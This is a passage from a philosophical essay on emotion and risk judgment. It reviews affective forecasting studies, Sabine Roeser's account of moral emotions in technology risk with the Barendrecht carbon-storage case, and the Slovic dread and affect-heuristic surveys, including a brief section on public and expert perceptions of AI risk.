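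Showing people that more is at stake does not necessarily change what they want done. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent, but it was 9.5 percent among those who had first answered the same question about a risk to a city of a million people. Yet those people gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other public concerns than the others did.

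### Predicting one's own feelings

Nobody can check how people would feel in an infertile world, but psychologists have checked predictions about smaller losses. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked students who had never been through a romantic breakup how happy they would be two months after one. On a scale from 1 to 7, they predicted an average of 3.89. Students whose relationships had ended within the previous two months reported 5.42, about the same as the other students.

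These were different people, and perhaps those who avoid breakups would suffer most from them. So the researchers also followed the same people through an event they could not control. They questioned voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 Texas governor's election and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George W. Bush, had predicted that a defeat would leave their happiness at 4.07, but it was 5.33. Bush's supporters predicted their own happiness fairly accurately.

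Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes of such errors, of which three matter most here. People may imagine the event itself wrongly. They may think only about the loss and forget everything else in their lives, which psychologists call focalism. For example, a mother asked how she would feel seven years after the death of a child does not think about her other child's school play. People also overlook how good they are at explaining losses away. Gilbert and colleagues call this immune neglect, by analogy with the body's immune system.

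The same errors may help to explain loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) gave 51 students $5 each, then tossed a coin to decide whether each student won another $5 or lost $3. The students expected the loss to affect them more than the gain. Those who lost were happier than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later. They had expected to dwell on their disappointment, but most thought about the $2 they still had.

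Participants in Kermer's experiments risked only three dollars of somebody else's money, but Merkle (2019), in *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, found a similar pattern among customers of a British bank who had their own money in the stock market between 2008 and 2010. They reacted about 2.2 times as strongly to losses as to gains when rating returns they expected, but only about 1.2 times as strongly when rating returns they had received. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) also report, from Kermer's experiments and a later study, that people's happiness after winning or losing is unrelated to how loss averse they are when they choose.

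Researchers dispute the size of the general error. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that part of it arises because researchers ask people to predict their feelings with a particular event in mind, but later ask how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. Levine and colleagues concluded that people predict fairly well how strongly they will feel about the event itself. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis had left out contrary studies and miscoded others. Levine and colleagues then made the recommended corrections and reported the same pattern. Both sides accept that people may overestimate how long their feelings will last.

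Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Accurate Prediction of Emotions Surrounding the Attacks of September 11, 2001*, followed 202 Americans for ten years, beginning within days of the attacks. Participants predicted how sad, afraid and angry they would feel about the attacks one, two and seven years later, and on average they were right to within a small fraction of a point on a five-point scale. But the attacks had already happened, so people could base their predictions on feelings they had at the time. Doré and colleagues warn that this would not help with an event that has never occurred, and Scheffler's scenarios are events of that kind.

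### A guide to value or to feeling?

A loss can be as bad as it seems in imagination even if people later feel better than they expected. The mother in the example may well be happier after seven years than she would have guessed, but her child's death is no less terrible for that, and nobody who told her about the research would expect her to take less care at the roadside. The point is even clearer with sudden extinction. Nobody would be left to feel anything, so if the badness of a loss consisted in how people felt afterwards, painless extinction would not be bad.

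People can feel calmer after a loss without judging it any better. A month after the election, Richards's supporters rated Bush more highly than they had predicted they would. He had not yet taken office, so they had learned nothing about how he would govern. In another of Gilbert's experiments, women read a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated in a collapsed playpen. Their fear and worry rose by 1.34 points on a nine-point scale when nobody was at fault, but by only 0.12 when the parents and babysitter had been careless. The baby in the story about carelessness was also gravely ill, which may explain some of the difference. But if blaming someone made the readers feel better, the death was still just as bad.

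The research is a stronger objection to arguments that use a predicted feeling as evidence. Scheffler's conjecture is partly a forecast of what people would feel and do, and focalism and immune neglect are reasons to expect them to cope better than he supposes. He could instead claim that people ought to lose interest in their projects, whether or not they would, but Timmerman disputes that claim. Whether loss aversion is a mistake depends on why a person dislikes losing money. An investor who avoids shares only because she expects to be miserable when they fall is making a mistake, but one who needs the money for her retirement may not be. Merkle accepts that loss aversion is a legitimate part of people's preferences.

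Focalism can also distort judgments of value directly. Someone who imagines going blind and thinks only of what they could no longer see will overlook the friends, music and work that remain, and so misjudge both how a blind person's life feels and how good it can be. Someone who imagines Jonas's world without aging can make the same mistake by picturing the missing children and forgetting the people who would still be alive.

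## Roeser's case that emotions perceive moral features of risk

Jonas wanted people to make themselves afraid by imagining disasters that may never happen. Sabine Roeser is more interested in the emotions people already have when someone plans a reactor near their homes. Roeser (2017) argued in *Risk, technology, and moral emotions* that these emotions can help people judge whether a risk is just and fair and whether it respects their autonomy.

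### Feeling and judging at once

Many psychologists hold a dual process theory, which divides thinking into two systems, one quick, intuitive and emotional, the other slow, analytical and more reliable. The theory suggests that a calculating expert is using a better system than a frightened citizen.

Roeser rejects this division because she thinks emotions can be cognitive and affective at the same time. Her example is guilt. To feel guilty, a person must feel the pangs and also believe that they did something wrong, and she regards these as two sides of one state. Guilt can also come slowly. An engineer who rereads her old emails after an accident may need a week of careful thought to realize that she ignored a warning, and only then feel guilty. In *Moral Emotions and Risky Technologies*, a set of slides for a talk, Roeser suggested that emotions belong to both systems or to neither, and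 perhaps to a "system 3".

But the engineer learned from the emails that she had done wrong, and felt the pangs afterwards. An emotion can contain a correct moral judgment without being the source of it. Roeser therefore needs a stronger claim, that emotions make people aware of moral features they would otherwise miss. Like defenders of the perception theory, she compares emotions to the senses. She holds that people typically become aware of moral qualities through emotions such as sympathy and indignation, though they can be mistaken.

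She calls this view affectual intuitionism. Intuitionists hold that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without deriving them from other beliefs. Traditional intuitionists thought these beliefs came from reason alone, whereas Roeser thinks they typically come from emotions.

### What a death count leaves out

Suppose the government can spread the pollution from technology B across the whole country, or confine it to one valley whose inhabitants get none of the benefits. Either way, B kills 150 people a year. The death toll is also the same whether the people in the valley agreed to the plant or were never asked, and whether its owners took every precaution or hid a fault. Most people would think these differences matter, and so does Roeser.

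In *An Emotional Deliberation Approach to Risk*, Roeser and Pesch (2016) link particular emotions to particular features of a risk. Sympathy and empathy can help people see whether risks and benefits are fairly distributed. Indignation can indicate that someone has imposed a risk on people against their will. Fear can indicate a threat to well-being, and enthusiasm can indicate a benefit.

*In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?* (Nyholm, 2020) gives a good example. In 2018, the *New York Times* reported that people in Arizona were throwing rocks at experimental self-driving cars and slashing their tires. One of Uber's cars had killed a local person, and nobody had asked the public to agree to the experiment. One man told the newspaper, "I don't want to be their real-world mistake." Even if the cars proved safer than human drivers, he would still have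 a complaint about consent.

Roeser also relies on surveys by the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues. When they asked laypeople how many people various technologies kill each year, the estimates came close to those of experts. But the two groups disagreed about how risky the technologies were. The experts largely equated risk with yearly deaths, while the laypeople also considered such things as whether the risk was voluntary, whether it was fairly shared and whether there were alternatives. This suggests that the laypeople did not disagree with the experts simply because they were ignorant of the numbers.

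Roeser attributes the difference to the emotions involved in laypeople's perceptions of risk, which make them more sensitive to moral considerations. She points out that philosophers raise the same considerations when they criticize cost-benefit analysis. Their agreement supports the considerations but weakens her explanation, because philosophers often reach them by argument. She could reply that these arguments start from emotional intuitions.

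Roeser and Steinert (2019), in *Passion for the Art of Morally Responsible Technology Development*, distinguish the acceptance of a risk, which is a fact about what people put up with, from its acceptability, which depends on reasons. The people in the valley might accept the plant because there is no other work, and it could still be wrong to build it there.

### Facts, logic and emotion

In 2020, a journal published a symposium on Roeser's book. In her reply to three critics, Roeser (2020), in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, lists three capacities that moral knowledge requires:

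- Empirical knowledge, to get the facts right.
- Logical reasoning, to argue consistently and to generalize.
- Emotion, to grasp what matters morally and what it means to the people affected, and to extend compassion from friends and family to strangers.

A toxicologist can find out that the pollution in the valley kills 150 people. Logic shows that a government cannot consistently refuse to pollute the capital for the valley's benefit and then pollute the valley for the capital's benefit. Compassion makes people notice that something is wrong with the arrangement in the first place.

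Roeser thinks observation, logic and emotional sensitivity can't replace one another, because each domain has its own way of checking mistakes. We can't show by experiment that an argument is valid, or work out by logic alone how many deaths a chimney causes. Similarly, she says, neither observation nor logic can replace emotional sensitivity in moral understanding.

This is a good argument that moral judgments require something besides facts and logic, since nobody can deduce from a death toll that unfairness matters. But it does not show that the something else must be emotion. Someone who learned as a child that it is wrong to endanger people for other people's benefit could calmly apply that principle to the valley. Roeser would answer that the principle came from somebody's emotional experience, because she holds that general moral beliefs grow out of concrete experiences and become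 less emotional as they become more abstract. That may be so, but someone can apply the principle without having had the experience.

According to the slides, moral emotions about risk need science and statistics to prevent probability neglect, paying too little attention to how likely a bad outcome is. Decisions about risk also need moral emotions to prevent "complexity neglect". So Roeser claims that emotions help people notice moral features of a risk other than its size, not that they help people get probabilities right.

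Roeser sometimes credits emotion with more than this. In *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates*, she says that higher barriers could have prevented the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima. Experts had proposed them, but others thought such a high tsunami unlikely, which Roeser blames on a lack of imagination. Those others could equally have misjudged the probability or failed to multiply it by the harm. Someone who felt no dread might well have recommended the higher barriers after taking a small chance of flooding seriously and considering how many thousands of people would lose their homes.

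### Carbon storage in Barendrecht

Roeser warns against two ways of handling public emotion. Technocrats dismiss it and rely on the numbers, while populists treat it as beyond question. She thinks the Dutch authorities were technocratic at Barendrecht, where they first planned to store captured carbon dioxide, and populist in Groningen, where they tried next.

Experts told worried residents that there were no risks. Roeser and Pesch describe a public debate at which two ministers announced that what the audience said did not really matter, because they had already decided. The audience was furious, and the government eventually dropped the plan. It then turned to the province of Groningen, where people said they did not want to be the "drain of the Netherlands". According to Roeser, politicians gave up there before anyone had seriously discussed the advantages and disadvantages.

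Roeser and Pesch propose a procedure they call emotional deliberation, in which residents and experts meet as equals to discuss their values and emotions as well as the science. They respond to one another, and the outcome is not decided in advance. Moderators ask questions such as "What are you afraid of?", "Under what conditions would you be less worried?" and "If you were in charge, how would you solve this problem?"

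We can imagine how this might have gone in Barendrecht. One resident says she is afraid that gas will leak into her daughter's school. An engineer explains how unlikely that is and how sensors would detect a leak, and she says she would worry less if the town could see the readings. Her neighbor believes the engineer but is still angry. When the moderator asks why, he says that a company will make the money while the town carries the risk, an objection that safety data cannot resolve. Asked what he would do in charge, he admits that the gas has to go somewhere and suggests paying towns that volunteer. A poll would have counted both residents as opponents without recording how their objections differed.

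Roeser and Pesch suggest that an emotion that persists after people have heard the evidence is most likely about values. This is doubtful, because Roeser herself says that fear of flying often survives evidence that flying is safe. The neighbor differs from a nervous passenger because he can give a reason that other people can assess, not because his emotion lasts longer. But if giving such a reason is the test, it favors people who are good at explaining themselves. Roeser and Pesch had hoped to help people whom conventional debates exclude because they lack training in that kind of talk. How well these people did would depend heavily on how skillfully the moderators helped them.

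They expected people to accept decisions more readily after such a process, but they only sketched the process and did not test it. Roeser and Steinert (2023), in *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, still called for research on how policy makers could best apply it. They also extended the idea to universities and companies. For example, they argued that an engineer who feels uneasy about a cheaper and less safe design should be able to say so at work. Roeser (2024) again described emotions as moral perceptions in a talk on public debate and art. Roeser has also said that decisions about the role of artificial intelligence should take emotions into account.

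### Other explanations of the public's fears

In *Moral Heuristics and Risk*, Cass Sunstein (2010) argues that everyday morality consists largely of simple rules that usually work, but that people go wrong when they treat them as universal principles. He thinks many moral reactions to risk involve this mistake. The rule against endangering people without their consent might be one of these rules. It makes sense for a surgeon with a single patient, but it would ban all traffic, since no driver can get the consent of every pedestrian. Roeser takes indignation to reveal a violation of autonomy, but Sunstein might explain it as the misapplication of a good rule.

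He admits that it is hard to find clear moral examples, in which people make the error intuitively but everyone would recognize it on reflection. This matters because we can show that someone who treats 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 1,000 is wrong without appealing to morality, but showing that a moral rule has misfired requires another moral judgment about when the rule applies. Roeser could say that we need moral emotions for that judgment too.

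Sunstein and Roeser give very different practical advice. When the public fears an unlikely danger, Sunstein suggests that the best approach may be to "change the subject", in a passage Kahan quotes in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*. Roeser would have officials ask what people are afraid of.

Slovic's view is closer to Roeser's. He thinks feelings are a useful guide to risk but that analysis should correct them. Roeser thinks each should correct the other. Analysis can correct a mistake about probability, but indignation can draw attention to an injustice that the analysis left out. Emotions can also correct other emotions, as when an engineer who is enthusiastic about a technology makes himself imagine being one of its victims.

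Slovic is less dismissive of the public than Roeser's contrast with him can suggest. Kahan and Slovic (2006) wrote in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular perceptions of risk as products of limited rationality. According to Nyholm, Roeser is particularly frustrated by Slovic's assumption that values are subjective or socially constructed.

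Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, distinguishes three theories of how people perceive risk. On the rational weigher theory, people weigh costs and benefits, and their emotions are a by-product of the result. On the irrational weigher theory, which he attributes to Sunstein, people rely on emotion instead of weighing carefully, and this distorts their judgment. Kahan prefers the cultural evaluator theory, on which people use emotions to work out which attitude toward a danger expresses their values. In his example, if people object to leaving nuclear waste to future generations because of the values that would express, estimating how likely those generations are to solve the problem does not answer the objection.

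Kahan, Slovic and colleagues tested the last two theories by asking people about nanotechnology. About 80 percent had heard little or nothing about it, but nearly 90 percent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings mattered more among people who knew more, whether they already knew something or were given information by the researchers. If feelings merely fill in for missing knowledge, they should matter less to these people. Kahan says this is not conclusive. Well-informed people may, for instance, have reached a verdict first and come to like or dislike the technology as a result.

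Kahan's theory is also a problem for Roeser. After a school shooting, he says, some people are horrified by the dead children and become more afraid of guns. Others are horrified that the law prevented the staff from carrying guns, and become more afraid of gun control. Roeser does not think both groups could be right about what to do, because she rejects the idea that moral truth differs from person to person. But she could say that each group has noticed something important and overlooked something else.

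This is harder to say about another of his examples, in which some patients fear catching HIV from a surgeon but calmly accept much larger risks from the operation itself. Kahan suggests that this fear can express disapproval of people whom the patients associate with AIDS. If so, the fear does reveal one of the patients' values, but that value is a prejudice.

### The critics in the symposium

Roeser replied first to the philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm. Hayenhjelm accepted that emotions can guide people in concrete, immediate situations, but pointed out that decisions about risk are seldom about such situations. In an abstract case, she argued, people can react only to someone's description of it. For example, an official could describe B's victims as 150 cases of lung disease, or begin with one girl's last week in the hospital.

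Roeser answered that emotions also play a part in thinking about distant and complicated situations, though they are fallible there. She added that reason struggles with complicated cases too, and that people who think abstractly may not understand what events are like for those living through them. Her reply is fair, but people's emotions would still depend on how the situation is described. Her best remedy is probably to let people hear several descriptions, which the deliberations she proposes could provide.

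Hayenhjelm also asked how we can tell correct emotions from mistaken ones without general principles to judge them by. Roeser replied that the moral truths themselves are the standard, but that our access to them is fallible, as it is on every other theory of moral knowledge. We should therefore compare viewpoints, and be humble even when we agree, because everyone may share the same mistake. Her reply shows that her theory is no worse off than its rivals. But the patient who fears the surgeon and the friend who finds that fear shameful may both be sure that their feelings fit the truth, and knowing that there is a truth won't help them work out who is right.

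Hayenhjelm's last objection was that one person with the right emotional and rational capacities could supply all the moral input, so the case for consulting laypeople should rest on democracy. Roeser agreed that one person could be enough in theory, but said that in practice everybody needs other perspectives, and different people are alert to different things.

Nyholm supports Roeser's practical conclusions but thinks she doesn't need her moral realism, by which he means the view that moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels. His simpler argument is that we should consult our emotions because they point us toward our values, and we should use the full range of our values in ethical reasoning. This argument does not require anyone to perceive moral facts, an idea that he says most philosophers reject, including most moral realists. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin joked that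 perceiving moral facts would require moral particles.

Roeser replied that such remarks are not arguments and that she was only drawing an analogy with perception. She agreed that people could reject her realism and still accept the rest of her theory. But she thinks an argument needs a true starting point as well as good reasoning. A racist who denies that all people have equal worth may reason coherently from there. She says compassion might persuade him even if argument does not.

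Nyholm's argument justifies asking the residents of Barendrecht how they feel. It helps less with the surgeon's patients, whose fear accurately reflects a value they would be better off without. We need some way to criticize that value, whether or not we accept Roeser's account of moral truth.

Steffen Steinert, a coauthor of Roeser's, asked whether people have any basic moral intuitions that are not emotional, and Roeser conceded that they might. He also suggested that emotions are evidence for basic moral beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves. Roeser said she found the distinction unclear, but it matters here because if an emotion is only evidence for a belief, a person can hold the belief without having the emotion, just as a color-blind shopper can know that ripe tomatoes are red.

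Steinert also asked how people can improve their moral emotions, and suggested night schools or lessons in the regular curriculum. Roeser agreed about the curriculum, and said that education in medicine, economics and technology should include moral and emotional reflection. She had also recommended art, but accepted that it can be fallible, manipulated and distorted, like every source of insight, and that people need a setting where they can reflect critically on it.

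### Important but not strictly necessary

Roeser told her critics that her book argued throughout that emotions are important, not that they are necessary. But in 2012 she had called emotions necessary for moral judgments about risk, and in 2016 she and Pesch wrote that they are necessary to grasp its ethical aspects. Even in her reply to the critics, she says that emotional sensitivity is irreplaceable in moral understanding. Her view is perhaps most consistent if we take her to mean that people can reason about general principles without emotion but usually need it to judge particular cases well.

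On that reading, Roeser has only a weak case against a judge who lacks dread but has other moral emotions. Such a judge could still feel compassion for the people in the valley and indignation that nobody had consulted them. Roeser says that fear is less clearly directed at moral matters than sympathy or indignation, and can reflect prejudice or phobia. In defense of fear, she points out that scientists worry more than the public about nanotechnology, presumably because they know more about it. But a colleague who had the same knowledge and felt no fear could list the same dangers.

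Her case is stronger against a judge who has no moral emotions. This judge could check whether the people in the valley had consented and how many of them would die. It could also understand the neighbor's complaint about fairness from a transcript of the meeting in Barendrecht, since he put it into words. But if everyone in the valley had signed a consent form because the plant was the only employer, a judge with a simple checklist would record that they had agreed, while someone who felt for them might wonder how much their consent should count.

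We could add a question about other jobs to the checklist, but no one can foresee every case, and Roeser gives good reason to expect a person with moral emotions to notice some of the gaps first. That person will also raise false alarms, like the mother who recoils from a vaccine only because it is new. If emotions are important but fallible, we need to know how often they reveal something real and how often they mislead, and we cannot learn this from a theory of moral perception.

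## Surveys and experiments on dread and the affect heuristic

The surveys that Roeser cites grew out of a study of voters in Oregon. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) gave members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands a list of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants judged how likely each one was to kill people, and others judged its benefits. Both groups gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item judged twice as risky would get 20.

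Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine scales. They rated whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether it is new, whether death comes at once or later, how well scientists understand the risk, and how well the people exposed to it understand it. They also rated whether people can protect themselves by skill or care, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, whether the risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or dread it.

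### Dread and unfamiliarity

Many of these ratings rose and fell together. For example, items that scored high for killing many people at once usually scored high for dread too. Factor analysis, a statistical method that combines each cluster of related ratings into a single score, produced two scores that captured about 80 percent of the variation. One, now usually called dread risk, is high for dangers that are catastrophic, deadly, uncontrollable and dreaded. The other measures unfamiliarity and is high for dangers that are new, delayed and poorly understood. People rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of almost every scale. They dreaded X-rays much less, although X-rays also involve radiation.

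The division was less clear in 1978 than later accounts suggest, because the dread scale correlated about equally with both factors. It became clearer when Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Dread now clustered with catastrophe and lack of control. The participants also ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as the Oregon voters had 35 years earlier. Nuclear power was no longer unusually unfamiliar, but it was still the most dreaded risk. Cars scored below average for dread but sixth-highest for risk.

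Technology A, with its rare catastrophe, would score higher on the dread factor than technology B. So the surveys suggest that people would call A riskier, although its expected death toll is smaller.

The dread and unfamiliarity factors come from averages over all the participants, so they describe differences between hazards rather than between people. They don't show that the people who feel the most dread also see the most risk. *Public health crisis as a stress test* analyzed what Americans thought about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, and found that the nine scales did not always divide into dread and unfamiliarity. Other methods can also predict how risky something will seem. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff collected judgments of 1,004 sources of risk. A computer analysis of texts and of the words people associate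 with each risk predicted these judgments about as well as the scales did.

### Experts, the public and AI

Experts and the public also disagree about the risks of artificial intelligence, which has no yearly death toll like those that guided the experts in Slovic's surveys. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things AI might do or bring about. Each participant rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk to themselves, usefulness and overall value. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average risk rating was 35 among the public and 19 among the experts, who also saw more benefit.

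The experts thought most of these developments were more likely than the public did. But the public gave higher ratings to the statements that AI will destroy humanity and that humans will no longer be able to control it. Catastrophe and loss of control are two of the main components of the dread factor, so these higher ratings seem to reflect dread, though the survey did not ask about it directly.

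Brauner's experts had chosen to work on AI, and people who like a technology are more likely to make it their career, so the experts' calm doesn't show that the public would worry less if it knew more. Other specialists are far more worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 people from 37 countries with experience in identifying or dealing with AI's harms. According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they considered 24 risks and on average gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. People who study harms may, however, be unusually worried to begin with.

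Nanotechnology is a similar case. Roeser says scientists worry about it more than the public does, but Brauner and colleagues cite a survey of 375 laypeople and 46 experts in which the laypeople saw more risk. Whether experts worry less than the public seems to depend on the experts and the topic.

### Why useful things seem safe

In the AI survey, people who saw more risk also tended to see less benefit. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts, where 0 would mean no connection and −1 a perfect inverse one. Psychologists have found the same pattern for many other technologies. It is puzzling because something can be both useful and dangerous, as a chainsaw is.

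In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Slovic proposed an explanation for the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit. According to *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, participants in the study also rated activities such as using pesticides on scales like good or bad, nice or awful, and dreaded or not dreaded. The inverse link was related to the strength of these feelings. Alhakami and Slovic concluded that people judge an activity safe and useful if they like it, and dangerous and useless if they dislike it. Slovic and colleagues call this use of feelings to judge risks and benefits the affect heuristic. By "affect" they mean only a "faint whisper of emotion", so a person could use the heuristic without feeling anything like dread.

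Participants might have given useful things lower risk ratings because they took "How risky is it?" to mean "How risky is it, all things considered?" and subtracted the benefits from the risks. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) ran two experiments to test whether feeling was responsible, reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*.

In one experiment, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars, pesticides and alcohol. About half of them had to answer each question within 5.2 seconds, with a countdown on the screen. If people fall back on feelings when they have no time to think, the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit should be stronger in this group. It was stronger for 19 of the 23 items. Students who could take their time and thought alcohol more beneficial did not think it any less risky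 (a correlation of 0.07), but those in a hurry tended to (−0.71).

Finucane also calculated the correlation between each student's own risk and benefit ratings across the items. It averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Slovic and colleagues later wrote that the link "increased greatly" under time pressure, which is true of alcohol but overstates the result of the experiment as a whole. The experiment also shows only that hurried people used some quick overall impression, which could have been an opinion they already held rather than a feeling.

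### Changing one side of the story

The other experiment tested the explanation more directly. Finucane and colleagues asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, all three texts described high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. No text mentioned both risks and benefits.

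For example, students who read about the high benefits of nuclear power were told that it does not use up fossil fuels or depend on imported oil. Neither point is evidence about whether a reactor might melt down. A student who judged benefit and risk separately would raise her rating of the benefits and leave her rating of the risk unchanged. If her risk rating also falls, something must connect the two judgments, and it could be a feeling. The text would make her like nuclear power more, and the risk would seem smaller when she used that feeling to judge it.

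The average ratings mostly moved in the predicted direction. After reading that nuclear power has a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, though they had learned nothing new about the benefits. Individual responses were less predictable, and the texts changed the intended rating only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45 percent of cases, stayed the same in 31 percent and moved the opposite way in 23 percent.

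Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts. They confirmed three of the four predictions:

| What the text said | Prediction | Average change on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefits seem lower | Benefits fell by 1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefits seem higher | Benefits rose by 0.74 |
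| Benefits are high | Risks seem lower | Risks fell by 0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risks seem higher | Risks fell by 0.14 |

The last prediction failed even though the texts convinced people that the benefits were low. In the original experiment, the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives had also failed to raise perceived risk. Efendić and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may be too dull to change how people feel. For instance, the text on natural gas explained that gas cannot power lights or electric motors.

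They also suggest that people may have some sense of how risk and benefit are really related. Society tends to ban things that are dangerous and useless, so a legal technology that is not very useful is probably not very dangerous. The nuclear text allows an even simpler inference. A reader who learned from it that nuclear power produced only a small share of the country's electricity could reasonably conclude that there were fewer reactors to go wrong than she had thought.

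If readers made such inferences in one condition, they may have made them in the others. Someone who learns that a technology is very useful might expect the government to inspect it carefully. A person who subtracts benefits from risks would also lower her risk rating on learning of a new benefit, so the experiment does not fully rule out the rival explanation it was meant to test. Efendić and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original showed that feeling caused the changes. The inverse link was stronger among American participants who reported a pleasant mood, but being in a good mood is different from having good feelings about natural gas.

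The experiments show that telling people about a technology's risks often changes their view of its benefits, and vice versa. Feeling is the most likely reason, but the experiments don't prove it.

### Is the inverse link a mistake?

The argument that people are mistaken when they judge riskier things to be less beneficial assumes that risk and benefit are unrelated in the world, or that riskier things tend to be more useful. Whether that assumption holds depends on which activities people are asked to rate. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) had about 600 young Swedes rate the risks and benefits of 64 activities, and found a correlation of −0.85 between the average ratings. But the activities included taking cocaine and shoplifting as well as reading and drinking water. Anyone who rated these correctly would produce an inverse correlation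 without relying on feelings.

On the Oregon list, average risk and average benefit were not significantly linked in either 1978 or 2013. One reason may be that the 2013 instructions, which closely followed the original wording, told people rating risk to ignore the benefits and people rating benefits to ignore the risks. That could have stopped them from subtracting one from the other. It can't be the whole explanation, because Skagerlund's inverse link was just as strong when one group rated only the risks and another only the benefits.

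A smaller study by Skagerlund and colleagues gives better evidence that the link is partly a mistake. They gave 41 students the same list and several mental tests. One was the cognitive reflection test, which contains questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

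Students who resisted the tempting answers showed a weaker inverse link between perceived risk and benefit, even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. This suggests that the link does not merely reflect the facts about cocaine and drinking water, since careful thinkers would then be expected to show it at least as strongly. But the sample was small, the result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers advise caution. The result also concerns hasty impressions in general, so someone who felt no dread but still had likes and dislikes could make the same mistake.

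### Fear compared with anger

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they can affect judgments of risk differently, which suggests that people don't judge risk simply by how bad they feel. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reasoned that fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. In one experiment, students wrote about something that made them afraid or angry, then judged how likely various good and bad events were to happen to them. The frightened students were more pessimistic than the angry ones.

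When a sure outcome and a gamble had the same expected number of deaths, people prone to fear tended to choose the sure outcome, while people prone to anger tended to choose the gamble. In our example, technology B is the sure outcome and A is the gamble, so the same person might choose B when afraid and A when angry, even though neither technology had changed.

This is a problem for anyone who treats a strong emotion as evidence about probability. The students' fear and anger came from whatever they had written about, so at least one group was adjusting its forecasts for no good reason. It also complicates Roeser's view that indignation can alert people to an injustice. Indignation is a kind of anger, so it might make people underestimate a danger even while it helps them see that someone has wronged them. But a resident who is angry with the company that runs a reactor has reason to distrust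 its safety claims, and may well think the reactor more dangerous as a result.

### Dread as an error or as a value

The rating surveys show that dread is correlated with high judgments of risk, but not which comes first. People might judge nuclear power risky because they dread it, or dread it because they judge it risky. Both could also result from something else, such as the belief that an accident would kill thousands of people who never agreed to the danger. In that case, Roeser would say their dread reflects a moral concern.

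In an experiment reported in Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019), participants received information about the emissions and health risks of different technologies and designed a power supply that would halve emissions by 2050. The researchers concluded that the public might support far more nuclear power if dread disappeared and opinions matched the actual risk. But a person might calmly reject nuclear power for reasons that information about emissions and health does not cover, such as the need to guard the waste for thousands of years or the possible use of plutonium in weapons. She would then choose less nuclear power than the health figures seem to justify, and researchers could easily treat her concerns as mistakes.

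This defense is limited because the people who rated risk in 2013 were told to consider the risk of dying. A lack of consent may make a death worse, but it doesn't make death more likely. Anyone who gave a technology a higher score because nobody had agreed to it was therefore answering a different question, however good their reasons for caring about consent.

The survey also asked how much safer each item would have to become to be acceptable, so participants could express such concerns there. The answers did not simply follow the risk ratings. Handguns got the highest risk rating, yet on average people thought their current level of risk was about acceptable. They wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer, and cars five to eight times safer. But in 1978, people had wanted larger reductions for the things they thought riskier. So at least in the later survey, people who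 rated something very risky were not just saying that something should be done about it.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could describe the same reactor, with the same chance of an accident, to two groups. They would tell one group that the people living nearby had voted for it, and the other that those people had not been asked. If the second group found the reactor less acceptable but thought an accident no more likely, its members would be responding to the lack of consent. If they also thought an accident more likely, they would be misjudging the probability, even if they were right to object.

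## How feelings respond to small probabilities and large numbers of victims

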